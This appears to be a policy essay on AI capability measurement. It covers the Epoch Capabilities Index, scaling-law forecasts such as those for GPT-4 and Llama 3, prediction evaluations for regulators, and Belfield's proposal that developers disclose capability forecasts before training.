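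Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on storing memories would get 9 points for its speed, yet Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede the point. They say the total could be misleading, other weights could be reasonable, and evaluators should report the whole profile.

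A different formula wouldn't solve the problem. Under the geometric mean, one of the averages that the Joint Research Centre's experts considered, a single zero makes the whole score zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would tie despite the large differences between them. The sum shows the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 but hides the gap in memory, whereas the ten rows show both.

The score also depends on whether the model is tested with tools. Developers often make up for a model's poor memory by giving it a search engine or a very long text to work from. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of general ability. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to compare a model's mind with a person's. A customer who wants to know what the product can do will care more about its results with the search engine on, so developers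 would need to state whether they tested the model that way.

Scores from different developers would be hard to compare because the definition specifies tasks but no fixed set of questions. People grade the answers by hand and can use the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues think this protects against saturation and training on the test, and they accept that different people may arrive at different scores. Readers of a research paper can look at the grading and disagree with it, but the grader in a developer's report would have an interest in the result.

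In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues were still using GPT-4 and GPT-5 to illustrate the method on its official website. Marcus co-wrote the paper, and a score for Astra on all ten abilities would have given him and Huang something specific to debate. The comparison with people also needs more work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the Google DeepMind levels and proposes its own list of abilities, says existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance.

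### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids both expert grading and human baselines by using the benchmark scores that already exist. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles the statistics that examiners use when pupils sit different papers. It assigns one number to each model, its ability, and two to each benchmark, its difficulty and its slope:

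expected score = logistic(slope × (ability − difficulty)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model's expected score is 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. With a slope of 1, a model with an ability of 2 should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and 27% on one of difficulty 3. With a slope of 3, the same model should score 95% and 5%. The slope reflects how much a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If they are about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

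This lets us compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models connect the benchmarks. Suppose that both slopes are 1 and that the easier benchmark has a difficulty of 1. Model R scores 73% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one, so the harder one has a difficulty of 3. Model P takes only the easier benchmark and scores 73%, so its ability is 2. Model Q takes only the harder one and scores 50%, so its ability is 3. Q is stronger than P despite its lower score, and the formula predicts that Q would score 88% on the easier benchmark.

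A computer estimates all the numbers together. It sets every ability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. If every model had taken every benchmark, there would have been 6,802 scores, so the method works with about four-fifths of the results missing.

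Only differences between abilities are meaningful, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index uses a scale with larger numbers, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150.

To make their ability scores easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues compared them with time horizons that METR measured. The scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. This is encouraging, though the horizons are disputed.

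### What one number leaves out

The formula assumes that a single number can represent a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". They chose it for simplicity. Suppose, for example, that Heron's four fields are four benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The formula must then predict the same score on all four. The closest fit to 98%, 96%, 94% and 32% is their average, 80%, which corresponds to an ability of about 1.4. For medicine, where Heron scored 32%, the prediction is 48 points too high.

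However, the method automatically produces the gap between predicted and actual scores, which is informative. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and that Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The team treats these results as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. Readers would learn much more from an index score if it were printed with the largest of these gaps.

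Faults in the data also affect the index. Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions but takes other results from outside sources. Ho and colleagues note that in those outside results, different models generally had different harnesses. The difficulty of new benchmarks is especially uncertain because few models have done well on them. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates that difficulty.

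### The trend and its revisions

Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Frontier models without this ability gained about 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. In data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5 (90% range 159.3 to 165.8), about 26 points above the leading model of November 2024, when the OECD settled its ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo are 17 points apart on the index, a difference that a shared grade of G.3 would not show.

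Epoch AI's trend line can serve as a forecast. If the next record-breaking model arrives on 31 December 2026, its expected score is 169.9 points, with a 90% range of 166.2 to 176.3. Anyone can check this forecast because it gives a date and numbers, which a forecast of "further gains" would not. But it comes from an outside body and applies to the best model from any company. A developer that knows its own training plans could make a more specific forecast about its next model.

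A model's score on Epoch AI's index can change after publication because all the scores are estimated together, and a new result for one model can shift the others. In the figures that Ho and colleagues published in December 2025, o1-mini scored higher than GPT-4.5, and o3-mini scored higher than Claude Opus 4. Both orders are reversed in the September 2026 data. Some of the change may come from the settings, since the paper tested the OpenAI reasoning models at high effort. The gaps were also small, and Epoch AI's ranges for these pairs overlap. A model report that quoted the index would need to give the edition's date and the range, and a reader comparing two reports would do better to look up both models in the same edition.

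### Looking for acceleration

Ho and colleagues suggest that the index could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress, which some researchers expect if AI systems take over AI research. The simplest test is to fit one line to the scores before a given date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. For the frontier as a whole, the slopes are 6 before and 14 after, a ratio of about 2.3.

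A developer could run the same test on its own models, but it would have so few data points that one model could change the result. On Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's models gained about 14 points a year between Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November, and about 15 points a year from then to Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026. If the second period ends instead with Claude Fable 5, released 12 days later, its rate is about 23 points a year, or 1.7 times the rate in the first period. Given the margin of error on Fable 5's score alone, that rate could be anywhere from 17 to 29.

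These are simple calculations from the first and last scores. A line fitted to all the releases would be steadier, but it would still depend on where the developer put the break and which models it counted. Epoch AI also made such choices when it sorted the models released up to February 2025 into reasoning and non-reasoning by hand, and treated every later model as a reasoning model.

A developer also has scores for its unreleased models, which would add data points that outsiders couldn't check. A steeper slope alone isn't enough to identify its cause. The rise in 2024 coincided with a new kind of model, and more computing power or better data could have a similar effect. To attribute a rise to AI doing the research, a developer would need separate evidence, such as the measures of research automation that some laboratories now publish.

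### What developers have taken up

Developers have shown more interest in indices than in levels. Google DeepMind funded the work by Ho and colleagues, and two of the five authors work there. Anthropic and Google both cite another outside index, the one that gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65. An index takes a developer little work, since someone else calculates it from results that mostly exist already, and a leading model scores well on it. A profile of levels would require the developer to test its model against people and to publish the abilities in which the model falls short.

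Developers' cards still describe overall ability in words, and readers can check these claims against an index. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 described the model as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's scores of 161.6 for Opus 5 and 162.5 for Fable 5 are consistent with that claim. But the 90% range for Opus 5, 158.9 to 164.7, is almost the same as the range for Fable 5, so the index could not have confirmed or ruled out a small improvement if Anthropic had claimed one.

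## GPT-4's published predictions and what followed

A developer can predict how its next model will perform by training smaller models and extrapolating from their results. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) was the first prominent case of a developer publishing predictions about a new model alongside the model's results. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems and its loss, which measures how well a model predicts text.

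Engineers can't adjust a training run as large as GPT-4's by trial and error. This was OpenAI's main reason for wanting training methods that behaved predictably at every scale. OpenAI also argued that estimating a model's capabilities before training could improve decisions about safety and deployment.

### The loss prediction

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. OpenAI fitted this formula to the losses of smaller models:

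L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the small runs. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the "irreducible" loss, which remains no matter how much compute the developer uses, because no model can predict every next word. Suppose c is 1, and the loss is 3 for a small model and 2 for a model with 100 times the compute. The part of the loss above c has halved, from 2 to 1. Another hundredfold increase in compute should halve it again, to 0.5, for a total loss of 1.5.

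OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to the losses of smaller models, none of which used more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and tested it on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

Predicting loss is useful to engineers, because a loss well above the predicted curve suggests that something has gone wrong. It is less useful to others, because a customer or regulator can't tell from a loss of 1.5 whether the model can write a working program.

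### The programming prediction

OpenAI therefore also predicted results on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems in the language Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that this formula was approximately true:

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α·C^(−k)

E_P is the average over a set of problems P, and α and k are positive constants. To calculate the left-hand side, a tester takes the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averages the logarithms and reverses the sign. The result is 0 for a model that always succeeds, and it rises as the pass rates fall.

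Suppose that this quantity falls from 4 to 2 when compute rises tenfold. Under the formula, it halves with every further tenfold increase:

| Compute, relative to the smallest model | Negative log of the pass rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 2 | 14% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 61% |

A developer that had trained only the two smallest models could predict a pass rate of about 61% for the largest. But the prediction is sensitive to small errors. It would fall to 51% if the second model's value were 2.2 instead of 2, and rise to 69% if the value were 1.8.

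OpenAI based its predictions on models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It says it registered them before GPT-4's training finished, using only information available before training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says its predictions for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI didn't explain that shortfall or say how large it was.

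The formula takes the logarithm of the rate at which a model solves a problem, and that logarithm is minus infinity if the model never solves it. OpenAI therefore left out the hardest problems and used only those that every model in the fit solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. This seriously limits the method's use for predicting dangerous capabilities, because the tasks that matter most may be those that small models can't do at all.

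The formula also predicts the average of the logarithms of pass rates, whereas developers usually report the average pass rate itself. A model that solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10% has an average pass rate of 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%. GPT-4's headline score on HumanEval was 67%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI published no prediction of that score or of GPT-4's results on the exams that attracted much of the attention, such as a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored in around the top 10% of test takers.

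OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge if a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew larger, so extending their results would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins" and hoped that this would become a common goal in the field. That would have been an improvement on the GPT-4 predictions, which OpenAI published only together with the results, without saying where it had registered them. Readers had to trust the company about when it had made the predictions, and they couldn't tell whether it had made others that failed.

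Readers also lacked the information to repeat OpenAI's calculation. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. Its charts show the smaller models' compute only as fractions of GPT-4's, so a reader can see that one model used a thousandth of the compute of another but not how much either used. For the loss prediction, readers also needed the code on which OpenAI measured the loss, which nobody outside the company had.

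In February 2023, an outside forecaster predicted GPT-4's properties using scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data or compute. In *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4*, the forecaster could check only some of them because OpenAI had disclosed so little about the model and its training.

### Forecasts by other developers

It is unclear whether OpenAI registered predictions for its later models. Other developers have since published forecasts with more of the supporting figures.

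Meta forecast how its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, would do on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions at school level. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) sets out the method. Meta first trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. At each level of compute it tried several sizes and identified the one with the lowest loss. The forecast then had two steps:

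1. Meta fitted a straight line relating training compute to the negative log of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer.
2. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating that quantity to accuracy. For this step it added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small ones.

The line gives an expected value for the large model, and the curve converts that value into a score. The 405-billion-parameter model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 3,800 times as much as the largest of the new small models. Meta reports that the forecast was only slightly too low.

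Meta disclosed the model's compute and size, so outsiders can examine this forecast much more closely than OpenAI's. But by 2024 ARC Challenge was a lenient test of a forecast. GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% on it, and near the top of an S-shaped curve a sizeable error in the first step barely changes the predicted accuracy. Meta also says its method makes a prediction possible before training starts, but gives no date for its forecast.

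Marin, a project that develops models in the open, has done what OpenAI proposed, at a smaller scale. *About Delphi* describes a family of models that Marin trained to forecast the results of larger ones. Before the largest run, which used 10^23 FLOP, the team registered a forecast of its final loss. The forecast was within 0.2% of the result, although it relied on models trained with about 1/300 of the compute. Marin also uses a two-step method to forecast scores on three benchmarks, including HumanEval, but the 0.2% figure applies only to loss.

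Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, described another of the team's forecasts, for a model with 129 billion parameters that uses only 16 billion of them for any one token. The team registered an expected loss of 2.252. According to a summary published with the post, the model's loss was lower. Because the team had registered a number, others can see both that the model did better than expected and that the forecast was off.

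| Forecast | Quantity | Compute gap | When the developer made it | Compute of the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss | Loss on private code | At least 10,000 times | Shortly after training began | Undisclosed |
| GPT-4, HumanEval | Average log pass rate on selected problems | At least 1,000 times | Before training finished | Undisclosed |
| Llama 3 | Accuracy on ARC Challenge | About 3,800 times | No date given | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
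| Delphi | Final loss | About 300 times | Before the run | 10^23 FLOP |

The best-documented forecast in the table, Delphi's, is also for the smallest model. Delphi's largest run used less than 1/300 of Llama 3's compute and barely reached the level at which the European Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. Its developers also had less at stake commercially. A company that publicly registers a forecast tells its competitors what it is training and may have to explain a disappointing result.

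### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Part of the difficulty comes from how testers calculate scores. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the calculation for five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They started with the probability a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. They then counted only the probabilities of the listed choices, and finally marked the question right if the correct choice had the highest probability.

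Each model family included models trained with different amounts of compute, so the team could measure how closely the score on each question followed compute. On ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. When the team restricted the probabilities to the listed choices, that share fell to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

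Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-way question a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if the three wrong answers share the remaining 0.6 equally, but wrong if one of them has all of it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the wrong answers' probabilities could differ by several orders of magnitude between cases where the correct answer's probability was the same. These differences don't cancel out over a whole benchmark. Using the Brier score, which takes account of the probabilities instead of marking answers only right or wrong, didn't help much.

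Meta's two-step method deals with this indirectly. The straight line predicts the probability of the right answer, which is the predictable quantity, and the S-shaped curve accounts for everything between that probability and the score. The method works if the large model divides probability between right and wrong answers much as the earlier models did. HumanEval has no listed wrong answers, which may have made OpenAI's task easier. Schaeffer and colleagues studied only multiple-choice questions and models with up to 13 billion parameters, so their explanation doesn't cover every kind of test.

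Many tasks also seem to have no simple trend to extend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, models improved suddenly, got worse, changed direction or showed no clear pattern. Small differences in setup could matter too. On CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, one research group's results followed a clean trend while another's rose and fell. Both groups had trained models on the same body of text, but they had used different model designs and different numbers of answer choices.

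The figure of 39% probably overstates the difficulty for a developer that controls its own experiments. Lourie and colleagues relied on other people's models, and found that one apparent lack of a trend arose because the models were too similar in loss. They also expect that better techniques may solve some of these problems. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is more optimistic and predicts benchmark accuracy from training compute without first predicting loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) accepts that such forecasts can be reliable under controlled conditions. There is good reason to want the forecast from the developer, because it can keep its data and training method the same across runs, while an outsider comparing models from several companies can't.

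*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network trained to forecast scores from the losses on individual tokens. It argues that averaging the loss over all tokens discards useful information and that no simple type of curve fits every task. This approach may produce better forecasts, but a regulator would need the network and its inputs to check them, whereas a calculator is enough to check a forecast from L(C) = aC^b + c.

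### Reinforcement learning and compute at answering time

The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3 were based on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting text. That made sense in 2023, when OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after the further training that turned it into an assistant. Later training now makes much more difference. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* notes that it can change a model's scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute. The mathematics scores that models can attain have also kept changing. A curve fitted to last year's models may therefore be wrong for this year's, even if the developer knows exactly how much compute it will use.

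Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how predictable reinforcement learning is. They collected 682 real training runs and used 11 language models and a range of statistical methods to predict the rest of each run from its first 20%, its settings, a description and parts of the code.

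Zhao and colleagues compared each forecast with the simple assumption that the last observed value would never change. A skill score of 0 means the forecast was no better than this assumption, and 1 means it was perfect. On loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. On reinforcement learning reward curves, the corresponding scores were 0.43 and 0.13. No method could reliably predict which runs would fail.

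The forecasters in this experiment had an easier problem than OpenAI did in one respect, because they had already seen the start of the run. The low score for curve fitting therefore suggests that formulas like those for GPT-4 may not forecast reinforcement learning well. But forecasters did better with more information, and the error on loss curves fell by 39% when Zhao and colleagues added the records of related runs. A large developer has thousands of such records, while outsiders have very few.

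Some evidence suggests that improvement from reinforcement learning can be made more regular. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a training method that the company says sustains a long, "log-linear" improvement, with performance rising by about the same amount each time the scale of training grows by the same factor. A developer could extend this trend to predict the results of a longer run, but a smooth trend found after training is weaker evidence than a forecast made before it.

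A developer can also raise a finished model's score by using more compute when it answers, either by letting it reason for longer or by giving it more attempts. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.9^10), so a forecast has to state the number of attempts.

In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, gave the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Leading models scored below 2% when the benchmark first appeared. OpenAI then reported 25% for its o3 model, which had used far more compute to answer. A forecast based only on pretraining compute cannot account for that extra compute. Open Philanthropy concluded that evaluations were closer to snapshots of current models than guides to future ones, and asked for research on predicting the gains from later training,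 better prompts and tools.

To forecast that its next model will score between 50 and 65 in medicine, the developer of Heron would therefore have to state how much reinforcement learning it plans, which tools the model will have, and how long the model may reason. These conditions make the forecast clearer, but they also allow the developer to argue that the forecast no longer applies if it changes its training plan halfway through. The developer could limit this problem by publishing a revised forecast when the plan changes and leaving the original on the record.

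### Scoring developers on their predictions

A developer might also show that it understands a model by predicting how the model will do on tests that haven't been run yet. Chan calls this a prediction evaluation in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a proposal written for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Chan proposes it because users will put a model in many situations that its testers never tried. A developer that can't predict the results of a few more tests probably can't predict what will happen in those situations either.

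Chan gives the example of a regulator that has to approve high-risk models before release:

1. The developer submits the model and its test results.
2. The regulator writes new tests of the same general kind, with a wider variety of inputs.
3. The regulator describes the new tests to the developer in detail, but keeps the developer in a monitored setting where it can't run them.
4. For each test, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed.
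5. The regulator or the developer runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

If the predictions are poor, the regulator could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring after release or block the release until the developer does better.

Chan suggests that accuracy close to 50% on yes-or-no predictions would be evidence of poor understanding. That threshold is too low for many tests. Suppose the regulator writes 100 medical tasks and Heron solves 32. A developer that predicted failure every time would be right 68 times without understanding anything about the individual tasks. A better test, which Chan also suggests, is to compare the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute. If the group also scored 68, the developer would have to score higher.

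Prediction evaluations may not be worth the trouble. As Chan acknowledges, a regulator with doubts about a model could simply run more tests, without asking anyone to predict the results. If the model behaves safely throughout, some surprising scores may not matter much. Prediction evaluations would also be pointless if everyone were equally bad at predicting. Some skill seems possible, since the assessors built with ADeLe ratings did clearly better than chance on unfamiliar tasks. These assessors could also act as a second control group, because a developer with full access to its own model ought to predict better than a statistical tool that uses only ratings of the questions.

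Cheating is a more practical concern. A developer could run the tests in secret and report the results as predictions, or, if it runs the official tests itself, adjust the results to match its predictions. To prevent this, the regulator could restrict access to the model, give the developer less time, or describe only some of the tests. But if these limits are too strict, even a developer that understands its model well will fail.

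A regulator might penalise underestimates of a dangerous capability more heavily than overestimates, because they may do more harm. Chan warns that developers would then have a strong incentive to overestimate. Suppose that Heron's developer thinks every medical score between 50 and 65 is equally likely, and that each point of underestimation is penalised three times as heavily as a point of overestimation. The developer would minimise its expected penalty by predicting about 61, although the middle of its range is 57.5. A regulator that knows its own penalty can allow for this kind of shift. Chan suggests judging the reasoning behind each prediction as well as the number, or penalising developers that consistently overestimate.

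Developers and outside testers could try this with little effort by writing down their expectations before each round of tests, as Chan recommends. The method requires an existing model, so it can't be used to predict what the next one will do. But a record of how accurate a developer's predictions were would help a government decide how much to trust any forecast the developer gave it before training a model.

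## A proposal to disclose expected capability before training

OpenAI published its predictions for GPT-4 together with the results, so nobody outside the company could use them to prepare for the model. A developer could instead disclose what it expects before training begins. In 2024 many leading developers made related promises, but none promised to publish a forecast.

### The Seoul commitments

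At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about their most capable models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists more companies that had signed by February 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them.

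Under Commitment I, companies assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". Under Commitment VII, they publish how they are carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit to society justifies. They should still share the details they can't publish with trusted actors, such as their home governments.

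In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, University of Cambridge researcher Belfield (2025) considers what these two commitments imply together. A company can't assess the risks of a model it hasn't trained without some expectation of what the model will be able to do. Belfield proposes that companies share that expectation and the plans behind it. This goes further than the commitments, because their phrase "as appropriate" lets a company decide that a particular model needs no assessment before training.

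### What a company would disclose

Belfield lists eight kinds of information that a company could share before a large training run:

- the dates on which it expects training to begin and end;
- the training compute it expects to use, in FLOP;
- a description of the training data, such as how much biological sequence data it includes;
- the model's expected capability level, and whether it will approach any risk threshold;
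- how the company will monitor capabilities and risks during training;
- the location, owner, energy source and computing power of the data centre;
- physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures;
- who will test the model, inside and outside the company, and what time and resources they will have.

With this information, outside testers could have staff ready when training ends, and security agencies could help protect the model from theft. Belfield also mentions schools, universities and job centres, which might need to prepare for the model's effects. After release, anyone with the original disclosure could check whether the company had done the testing it promised.

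Belfield suggests that companies could express expected capability on the scales in their own safety policies, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. But each company defines its own levels, so two companies' forecasts would not be directly comparable. Belfield also doesn't ask for a number, a range or a degree of confidence, so a company could give a forecast too vague to check.

The other items let outsiders cross-check the forecast. Scaling laws imply that training time, compute, the amount of data and expected capability should be roughly in proportion. Belfield argues that outsiders can have more confidence in all four if they are, and have a reason to ask questions if they aren't.

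### A hypothetical disclosure

Suppose that Heron's developer is about to train its next model. The current Heron scored 32 in medicine, and its predecessor, which used a tenth of the compute, scored 14. The company's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 60 or more. It sends a regulator this disclosure:

| Item | What the company discloses | What the regulator can work out |
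|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 March to 9 June | Training will last 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds |
| Data centre | 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second in sustained use | It can perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in that time |
| Compute | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | This matches the dates and data centre, and is ten times the current Heron's compute |
| Data | 20 trillion tokens, with the same share of medical text as before | Under the rule that compute is six times parameters times tokens, the model will have about a trillion parameters |
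| Expected capability | 35 to 40 in medicine, below the threshold | The last tenfold increase in compute added 18 points, and another 18 would give a score of 50 |

The dates, data centre and compute are consistent, but the forecast looks low, so the regulator would ask why ten times the compute should add only 3 to 8 points. The company might have a good reason, such as evidence from smaller models that progress on this test is slowing. But suppose it finds that its forecast left out the reinforcement learning planned for after pretraining. It would then revise the forecast to between 50 and 65. Because the new range includes the threshold, the company would start work on the safeguards and the regulator would book medical testers for June.

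The finished model scores 63 on the same test, which is within the revised range and 23 points above the top of the original one. The result therefore tells the regulator about the company's forecasting as well as about the model. The regulator also has to check that the company followed its plan, because if the company had used three times the planned compute, the score would be weak evidence about the quality of either forecast.

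Such a check is limited because nearly all the figures come from the company, which could submit false ones that agree with one another. Satellite images of the data centre offer some independent evidence, since, as Belfield notes, they can show gas turbines or a connection to a power plant. Benchmark scores also follow compute less regularly than loss does, so a mismatch is a reason to question the forecast but doesn't prove it wrong.

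### Burden, risk and commercial secrets

Belfield considers three difficulties, one of which is the burden on companies. He replies that a large training run already involves months of planning and risk assessment, so the cost of documenting it would be a small fraction of the total. He also argues that companies will already have all the information on his list.

Disclosure could also increase risk, for example by showing attackers where a company's security is weak. Belfield would therefore have companies tell the public less than they tell the government. A company could state publicly that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its government which measures it uses and which of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, it has reached. He thinks there is less reason to hide the location of a data centre, because the largest ones are increasingly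 easy to identify.

Commercial sensitivity is harder to deal with. Competitors could use training dates, compute and expected capability to estimate when a model will appear, how good it will be and what it cost. Belfield says that companies and governments must weigh this against the benefits of publication, but he doesn't do so for any of these items. His paper therefore leaves open whether the public or only the government should receive the capability forecast.

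Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, distinguish more clearly who should receive which information. Developers would share information about upcoming training runs only with governments. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, harms and safeguards, but a developer would have to contribute information to receive any. At least one company has accepted something similar in principle. In a comment to a US government agency, Anthropic (2023) proposed that developers register details such as their computing infrastructure, expected completion date and safety plans with their home government before training.

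Companies would make the reports, and they may be less willing to report bad news. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One statement was that companies should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold. Both groups agreed on balance, but respondents from the private sector gave it an average of 0.5, compared with 1.33 for everyone else.

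Delaying publication could resolve part of the conflict. The company could give a dated forecast to its government before training and publish it with the model report. Competitors would then learn little in time to use it, and readers could still judge the forecast. But schools and job centres would not get advance warning, which is one of the benefits Belfield wants.

Competition law is a related concern, because companies that privately exchange their costs and release dates could use this information to avoid competing. Belfield argues that disclosure to the public or to governments should not raise this problem. If companies need to share security practices with each other, they could limit the exchange to what is necessary or send it through a third party or a government.

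Belfield's argument is strongest for confidential reports to governments. Competition authorities have sometimes also objected to public announcements, when companies appeared to use them to signal future prices to one another. But a capability forecast is not a price, and it would benefit customers as well as competitors. The legal risk would be greater if companies used one another's training dates to agree to slow development, a case Belfield doesn't address in his reply.

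### Whether companies already have the forecasts

Belfield's answer to the concern about burden assumes that companies already have the information. They almost certainly do for dates, compute and data centres, because they have to plan and pay for them in advance. His evidence is weaker for capability. He writes that companies "should have" predictions in order to fulfil their Seoul commitments, but a company may not yet have done the work it promised. The published forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3 covered loss and particular benchmarks, not whether a model would approach a threshold for a danger such as biological weapons.

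Other evidence also suggests that forecasting was not yet routine when Belfield wrote. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, urged developers to "attempt to forecast the capabilities of future models". An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three companies' policies typically scheduled tests during training and before and after deployment. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, "before training" received the least support of six possible times for checking whether a model exceeds a threshold.

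Some companies would therefore have to produce a new forecast to comply with Belfield's proposal, which would take more work than copying out an existing one. That may be a good reason to require one, because if a company replied that it couldn't predict whether its next model would cross a threshold, its government would know to arrange closer monitoring during training. But a disclosure rule could discourage companies from making forecasts that might embarrass them, or lead them to make vague ones.

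### Earlier proposals in the UK and the US

Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone had raised a similar concern about safety tests in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, published by GovAI in 2023. They suggested that companies might avoid tests that could reveal risks, so the government might need to assure them about how it would use the results, and perhaps protect them from some legal liability.

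The proposed scheme was a voluntary pilot. Developers would send a "training run report" to the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence, ideally at least a month before training, and update it during training and before and after release. The reports would cover compute and the results of capability tests. A policy manager and two technical experts would analyse them. Only a few trusted officials would see the full versions, to reduce the risk of leaks.

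Mulani and Whittlestone expected officials to use the compute figures to forecast capabilities themselves. Belfield proposes that the company submit its own forecast, which officials could compare with theirs. The company knows much more than officials do about its data and training methods, but it also has more reason to choose a forecast that suits it.

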